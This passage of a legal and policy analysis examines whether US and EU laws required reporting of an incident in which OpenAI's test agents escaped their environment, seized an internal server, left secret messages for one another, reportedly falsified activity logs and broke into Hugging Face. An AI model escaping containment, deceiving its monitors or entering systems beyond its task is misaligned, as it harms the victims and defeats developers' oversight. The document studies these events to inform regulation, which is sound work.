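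The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use. A chatbot sold for conversation or general help is not ordinarily a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms or tell it they want to die. The device rules give a manufacturer 30 days to report a teenager's death if its faulty infusion pump contributed to it, but require no report if months of conversation with a general-purpose chatbot did.

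### Crashes of automated vehicles

Road safety is the clearest exception to existing laws' poor coverage of AI incidents. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered more than a hundred named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. This Standing General Order covers driverless taxis and systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which someone dies or goes to hospital. They report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly.

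NHTSA publishes the data for anyone to download. Dixon and Frase mention more than 736 reported crashes linked to Autopilot between 2019 and 2023. No federal agency publishes a comparable count for chatbots or AI agents.

This was possible partly because NHTSA already had the power to demand safety information from car makers and force recalls, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. It could also name the companies that had to report. Crashes are also easy to recognise. The order applies if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting by arguing that the human driver was at fault.

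It also helps that other people see crashes. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine. The omission was unlikely to last, because there was a victim, witnesses and video. When an AI agent quietly enters a neglected server, outsiders have much less evidence to check a company's report against.

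The order also has gaps. It covers only crashes, so a company need not report a driverless taxi that runs a red light and hits nothing. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of what happened as confidential business information. The data also omit the distance each company's vehicles have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

Another regulator could copy much of the design: named companies, a clearly defined event, and a test of whether the AI system was running rather than whether it was at fault. The legal authority is harder to copy because no federal agency has power like NHTSA's over companies that make general-purpose models.

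### Hacking law and misleading claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, does not require anyone to report incidents. It is relevant to AI incidents because AI agents have done things that look like crimes. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the act, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, disabling computers across the early internet.

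Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, calls it a crime to knowingly exploit an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* takes a similar view of what OpenAI's agents did, had a human done it. But the act punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. An AI agent is not a person in law, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

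Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round this, using a part of the act that applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to have a highly capable model work on exploiting software with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But recklessness in this provision concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional. HSF Kramer sees the same obstacle in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, where recklessness concerns the harm that a deliberate act may cause.

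Intent remains an obstacle despite the Morris case, which Cohen and colleagues also cite. Robert Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers and misjudged how much damage it would do, whereas OpenAI set its agents to hack inside a test environment that it meant to be closed. A prosecutor might argue that a company that orders an agent to break into things intends the break-ins that follow. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI for illegal access, but an executive order cannot remove the offence's intent requirement.

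Civil suits for negligence look easier, since the injured company would have to show only that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that each new break-in makes the next one easier to foresee. But a lawsuit or prosecution can begin only after someone learns of the intrusion and traces it to a developer. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a model's safeguards, including the risk assessment behind it and who approved it. These records would be very useful to a safety regulator, but the CFAA does not require companies to send them to anyone.

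The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella write that these could include hiding known security weaknesses or making claims about safeguards that turn out to be wrong. A developer would risk FTC action if it promised customers that its agents could not leave a test environment while knowing that they had. It would be much safer if it had promised nothing, though silence can be deceptive if it leaves customers with a false impression of something important. The FTC would also have to find out about the incident before it could act.

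The FTC can demand information from companies without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. This authority is the nearest federal equivalent to NHTSA's power over car makers. But the FTC used it for a single inquiry, which did not require the companies to report each later incident.

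### The Hugging Face attack under each law

According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories during the July attack. The attack was serious, but it is hard to find an older law that clearly required a report.

| Law | Who might have had to report | Did the attack trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| State data-breach laws | Hugging Face | Probably not. The customer content that agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to the hacking test, and the only customer records were technical data about searches |
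| GDPR, Article 33 | Hugging Face, for users in Europe | Possibly, if the search data or account credentials could identify people and put them at risk |
| SEC rule | Neither company | No. Neither had publicly traded shares |
| CIRCIA | Possibly either company | No. The rule was not in force |
| NIS2 | Hugging Face, if its services fall within the directive | Unclear. The intrusion was serious, but the directive's scope and the "significant incident" test would both have to be met |
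| FDA device rules | Nobody | No. There was no medical device |
| NHTSA crash order | Nobody | No. There was no vehicle |
| CFAA | Nobody. It contains no reporting duty | A court might find a violation, but none has ruled on intent in such a case |
| FTC powers | Nobody, unless the FTC demands information | Only if a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly |

The entries on data reflect what Hugging Face knew after its investigation, as quoted by Schneier. On 16 July, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. If it had known when it cut off the intruder on 13 July that personal data were involved, its 72-hour deadline would have expired on 16 July. Its announcement that day mentioned law enforcement but not data protection authorities, though the company may have contacted them without saying so.

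All the possible duties in the table that were in force fell on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what the agents were, why they had attacked and what safeguards it had switched off, but it had no duties under these laws. Its own customers' data were unaffected. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four other services, and each owner had to work out whether the event was reportable. The older laws therefore made nobody responsible for reporting the incident as a whole.

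Agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says it has no evidence linking agents' use of exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May to the July attack. If the accounts that were taken over held personal data, any duty to report the intrusions would again have fallen on Hugging Face, once it noticed them.

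### Would a special duty only duplicate existing law?

Some lawyers and businesses are wary of adding another reporting regime. HSF Kramer argues that, for victims, most of the rules on cyber incidents "apply exactly as before" when the attacker is an AI agent. On this view, the law already deals with stolen data, disabled services, injuries and investors' losses, whether software or a person caused them, and a separate duty to report AI incidents would mostly produce a second report about the same event.

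A single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* recounts from a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government. Duplicate reports take up time during an attack, when the people filling in forms may also be the people needed to stop it. Many comments on CISA's proposal asked for closer alignment with other federal rules. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

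Legislators can avoid much duplicate reporting by letting one report satisfy several laws. CIRCIA allows this when another agency already receives substantially similar information and has agreed to share it. Duplication is a weaker objection when the reports would come from different companies, because they may know different facts. Hugging Face could describe the damage to its servers, but only OpenAI could explain how the agents had got out.

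Existing law does not cover every harm that matters. The older reporting laws, for example, cover a chatbot user's death only if the chatbot counts as a medical device. It is harder to argue for covering events that have not yet harmed anyone, because the case for staying out of a company's internal affairs is stronger there.

OpenAI had such an event in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages, and gave themselves administrator powers. Over the next eight days they installed tools that let them run commands on the server and shared credentials with one another. Their activity overloaded the server, which stopped working late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI's responders found the compromise and took the server offline. Testing resumed two days later.

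None of the older laws described here clearly required a report of this incident to any authority. No customer data leaked, no one was injured, there was no sign of a material loss, and OpenAI was not a listed company. CIRCIA was not in force, and even if it had been, it would have applied only if OpenAI was within its scope and an outage on an internal research server counted as substantial. On 8 July agents got out again through a different flaw in the same server software, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

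A report on 5 July might not have helped, because the leaders handling the incident had missed the significance of the agents' messages and OpenAI might well have described an ordinary fault in a package server. A law that requires reports only after harm would not have required even that report. To cover the June compromise, a law would have to make an AI agent's escape from its developer's controls reportable even if it caused no harm.

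## "Critical safety incident" in California, New York and Illinois law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the United States. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and one of them, a model deceiving its own developer, counts even if no one is harmed.

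State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. Reports under SB 53 go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, but the wording of the fourth is more open to dispute than most accounts of the law suggest.

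### Who must report, and how fast

SB 53, as signed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

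| Duty or penalty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
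| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The fine depends on how severe the violation was, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine. Businesses that use a frontier model but have never trained one have no duties under the act.

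The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Unreleased models count too, so OpenAI could not have cited the fact that one of the models in the attack was still in development as a reason not to report.

While the bill was before the Assembly, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the 15-day deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which the act does not grant. The act does let developers amend a report when they learn more, which answers most of the objection to the deadline.

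### Three kinds of incident that require harm

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them | At least one death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, on the natural reading | No. The damage was far too small |
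| Loss of control of a model | At least one death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights, the first clause does not require the developer to report the theft until it leads to someone's injury, which is too late for a warning to be of much use. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. A developer could therefore believe that a thief was about to use its model against people and still have no duty under SB 53 to call the police.

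Legislative staff seem to have expected the 24-hour rule to apply more broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), written for a hearing in September 2025, said a developer would have to alert law enforcement if, for example, it found that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. As the act is worded, that discovery would probably not count as a critical safety incident until the weapon had caused harm.

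The act contains two versions of the clause on weights. In the part that protects whistleblowers, access to weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. So the same theft could be a critical safety incident when an employee seeks protection for speaking up, but not when deciding whether the company must report it.

The second clause depends on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to mass harm in a single incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded control, but the attack came nowhere near the required scale. A fall in either company's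 value would not have counted towards the billion dollars, because the act does not count lost equity value as property damage. The state also could not combine the Hugging Face attack with the break-ins at the Medicare portal and elsewhere, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

Under the third clause a single injury is enough, but the act does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the clause covers some harm from chatbots. If a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the death is a type of harm the clause covers, but the chatbot may have been running where and how its developer intended. A family's lawyer might call its responses a loss of control. The developer, which initially decides whether to file a report, would more likely call them a failure of its safeguards. The catastrophic-risk clause would not apply, because it requires more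 than one death.

### Deception, and whether the law excludes tests

Only the fourth clause could have applied. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's investigation, OpenAI's agents left secret messages for one another; about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also reportedly faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving whoever reads them.

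SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is narrower in two ways than press accounts suggest. These accounts often explain the state's conclusion by saying that the law does not apply to tests. KQED wrote in July that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

First, the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception. If a model escaped during a test and its actions injured someone, the developer would still have to report the loss of control.

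Second, the exclusion covers only some tests. The deception has to occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack. As KQED put it, the models were told to hack but not to leave the building. The exclusion better fits another test KQED describes, in which an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. A developer that set up a similar test to see whether a model would lie to its monitors would not have to report it if the model did.

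OpenAI would be stretching the word "designed" if it replied that a hacking test with the safety filters switched off invites models to get around any obstacle, including monitoring. OpenAI meant the test environment to stay closed, and it did not set out to learn whether agents would falsify their logs.

The clause's last condition, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is a bigger obstacle to reporting. The incident arguably meets it, because hundreds of agents coordinated in secret, exploited unknown flaws and attacked a real company with no human directing them, which makes a far more damaging attack easier to imagine. The arguments against are that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did limited damage, and that the act sets no baseline for judging whether risk has "increased". The act also provides that courts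 should interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours reporting. No court has yet ruled on the point.

Another reason not to treat Snow's statement as final is that he made it on 10 August, before METR published its findings about the logs on 26 August. His office may already have known about the deception, but the legislators at the hearing could not have read about it in METR's report.

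The exclusion of tests does not apply to some of the other break-ins. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was researching medical spending rather than being tested. That incident falls outside SB 53 because nobody was hurt and there is no evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

### The state's defence of the law

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That fairly describes the law, which legislators deliberately kept narrow. For example, there would be little reason to report the theft of OpenAI's customer list as an AI safety incident.

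This answer is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, in which the AI company's own models carried out the attack. The findings at the start of the act list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among legislators' concerns. They also describe timely reporting as a way to help the government respond when threatening capabilities emerge. Reporting the attack would serve those purposes, even if the attack does not meet the act's definitions.

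Newsom's office gave a different reply, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of a critical safety incident is not on the list, and the department can only advise. Changing what companies must report requires a new law. Legislators plan to take this up in 2027, including by making companies report when they lose control of AI agents, according to La (2026), in *Is one death from AI too many?*

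### How legislators narrowed the definition

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, to hire outside auditors and to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected mainly that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then commissioned an expert report, which recommended, among other things, that developers report incidents. Wiener based SB 53 on that report.

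The reporting definition was still broad in July 2025, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's first *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) shows. Most of the requirements that an incident involve physical harm came later.

| Clause | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
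| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | Any deception to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

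Lowering the number of casualties from 100 to 50 made more incidents reportable, but the other changes made reporting rarer. In its September analysis, the committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and listed other concessions. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030. Anthropic supported the resulting bill. The Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups still opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

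These late changes probably determined whether the law covered the Hugging Face incident. The agents had run code on Hugging Face's machines and copied private files, so the company could very likely have shown some damage to its property, which would have been enough under the July bill's clause on loss of control. The falsified logs would also have been easier to bring under that bill's clause on deception, which did not require showing an increase in catastrophic risk. The July bill would also have covered a plain theft of weights.

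The veto of SB 1047 is therefore only part of the explanation. Newsom's published reasons for the veto did not require SB 53 to omit property damage or the theft of model weights. Legislators gave up coverage of both during negotiations a year later.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text largely supports this, though Wiener was then running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right.

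The version that legislators sent to Newsom in 2024 required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that gave them a reasonable belief that one had happened. Incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. None of these required an injury, and there was no exclusion for tests.

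The Hugging Face attack matches at least two of these descriptions, because no one had asked the agents to attack the company and the controls meant to contain them had failed. But SB 1047 also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on a website for sharing AI models did not demonstrably increase that risk. It could make much the same argument about the deception clause in SB 53, so Wiener's claim is likely to be correct but not certain.

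SB 1047 might also have led to an earlier report. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server, which responders discovered on 5 July, could have been reportable as a critical failure of controls before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. However, OpenAI's staff might not have recognised the takeover as such a failure, since they soon let testing resume.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had also opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna said regulation should come from the federal government.

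### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days. Both take effect in 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026.

New York narrowed the RAISE Act much as California had narrowed its bill. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents much like SB 1047. It included the escape of model weights and critical failures of controls if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. New York kept the shorter deadline and set higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million.

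A shorter deadline matters only if the event is reportable, and even then its value varies. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, sooner than either deadline would have required. But OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, and the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. A 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, so under either one a government would have had the facts at least two weeks earlier. That government would have been an American state's, though, and someone there would still have had to tell Australia.

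### California's investigation and lawsuit

California began investigating the Hugging Face attack without a report under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation by early September 2026. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

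In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still come into the case. Its duty to report incidents would not be the only relevant part, because the complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and a large developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its published safety framework.

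In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the best available figure for how many such events one developer has had, though it is one side's account in a lawsuit and some of the cases may have been trivial. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, and no such injury is known. Unless some of the cases involved reportable deception, OpenAI may not have owed the state a report on any of them. For this kind of event, at least, the law appears to leave most incidents outside any reporting duty.

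Bonta's powers have not produced a full account either. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. His investigation also began only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly.

No company is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report under SB 53. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the state's online portal for these reports but doesn't give the number received. Companies may have filed reports without the public knowing, since the act exempts them from public-records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was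 "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first official indication should come in 2027, when Cal OES must start producing an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

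## "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union, although California officials concluded that the company did not have to report it to their state. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, requires some AI companies to tell public authorities about *serious incidents*. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack counts as one.

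Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it causes any of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except that a breach of fundamental rights law does not have to be serious to count. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn wide criticism from industry. If a company's agent damages someone's server, for example, the company has to judge for itself whether the damage is "serious".

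### Two duties to report

The Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers *high-risk AI systems*, which include products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and biometrics, and AI built into goods already subject to EU safety rules. Article 55(1)(c) covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning the most powerful models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Both duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

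| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Article 55(1)(c): general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days under the code of practice |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not a category | 5 days under the code |
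| Death | 10 days | 10 days under the code |
| Other harms on the list | 15 days | 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | Each country sets its own penalties. For most duties on high-risk systems, the Act's ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | In practice, from December 2027 at the earliest | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

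The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to report to it "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The deadlines in the right-hand column come from a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance with the Act, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

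Under the code, a provider first reports what it knows about the harm, who was harmed, the model involved, the events that led to the harm, and the company's response. It then updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

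Article 55 covers some harms that the American laws miss. Suppose again that a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is not ordinarily a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. But if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk and led to the death, even indirectly, the model's provider has to report it. Under the code, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough, and the provider has 10 days to report. However, the provider may never hear of the death.

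### Article 73 binds almost nobody yet

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the trade publication Forkast, postponed most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

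It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 was delayed along with the other rules. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it could have taken effect on the original date. But Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules when it described the planned delay.

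The practical result is probably the same on either reading. Section 1 of Chapter III sets out the criteria that make a system high-risk. Until those criteria apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 applies to no one.

The maker of the biased hiring tool therefore has no duty to report under the Act before December 2027, although Article 73 was written for this kind of product. Even then, a tool that was already on the market will generally stay outside the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes the design.

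Guidance on Article 73 also appears to exist only as a draft. The Commission published it on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. The draft covers only high-risk systems, so it does not settle what makers of general-purpose models must report.

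Many of the authorities that would receive the warnings were not ready either. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities the Act requires. The Omnibus moves some of their work to the AI Office. When the same company makes both a system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office becomes the only supervisor and receives the serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For example, if OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office.

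### The duty is on models, but the definition is about systems

Article 55 is the duty that matters for now, but its borrowed definition of "serious incident" fits it badly. The definition covers incidents involving AI *systems*, while Article 55 binds the makers of *models*. The Act distinguishes between the two, and a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window or software tools. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that a system and the model inside it can come from different companies with different obligations.

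The mismatch causes little trouble when one company makes both the model and the product. OpenAI's agents were models connected to software tools, so they count as AI systems on any ordinary reading. Problems are more likely when another business builds the product. Suppose a start-up sells a companionship app that runs on a large developer's model, and a user dies. The start-up knows about the death but probably has no duty to report it, because its app is not high-risk and it did not make the model. The developer has the duty but may know nothing about the user. A business that adapts a model does not usually become its provider. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this generally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

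The definition also fits the theft of model weights poorly. Copying the weights does not make a system malfunction, and does not itself cause any of the four harms. On the wording of Article 3(49) alone, the developer would have nothing to report until someone used the stolen model to harm people or property. The position in California is similar.

Break-ins by AI agents have a similar problem. An agent that enters a stranger's server and looks around has not killed anyone or disabled a power grid, and it may have done no serious damage. The best remaining argument for calling the break-in a serious incident is that it breached a law protecting fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so reading Europeans' personal data without permission might qualify even if nobody loses money. Reading only source code or test answers would not.

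### The code of practice adds cybersecurity breaches

The code of practice deals with both problems by adding a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which providers have five days to report. The summary by act legal lists cyberattacks and the copying of model weights as examples. A break-in or theft would then be reportable before anyone had suffered one of the four harms.

However, the code is voluntary, and a provider may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission can encourage companies to follow the code and can take their conduct into account, but neither the Commission nor the code can add a fifth harm to the four that legislators wrote into the definition. If a company argued that it owed no report because none of the four harms had occurred, the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say, and it has not ruled on this question.

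The code still has some influence on the companies that signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta declined. If a Meta model and a Google model broke into similar companies on the same day, Google would have committed to reporting within five days, while Meta could rely on the Act's narrower text.

Under the code, providers must also report information about near misses, but only as part of a full report on a serious incident, which has to include patterns from their monitoring that are probably connected to the incident. OpenAI's agents took over an internal software server in late June, before they attacked Hugging Face. That takeover probably did not need its own report, unless it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Once OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, however, the code required it to explain what had led to the attack.

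### Research, testing and unreleased models

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model or system before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

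This exclusion is wider than California's. It might even cover the Medicare break-in, which California's does not cover, if the agent was running on an unreleased model as part of its training.

There are several arguments that the Act can still cover a model its developer has not released:

- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, in the text that Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces. This would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.
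- A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training.
- The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count everything a provider builds from the same main training run as one model. An unreleased version of a model already on sale would therefore not be a new, exempt model.
- The Act's preamble excuses models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some models a company never sells are covered, for example one that does essential work on a product it does sell.

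None of these arguments is conclusive. Guidelines and preambles do not bind courts the way the articles of a law do, and the Act defines a provider partly by whether it puts something on the market. The arguments are strongest for a new version of a commercial model and weakest for an experimental model that shares no training with anything on sale and that only its research team uses.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks a real company is operating in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets up to gather data. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment, so a court could find that the exception covers only planned trials. A company that planned a careful real-world trial would then have more duties than one whose agents escaped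 by accident, which would be odd.

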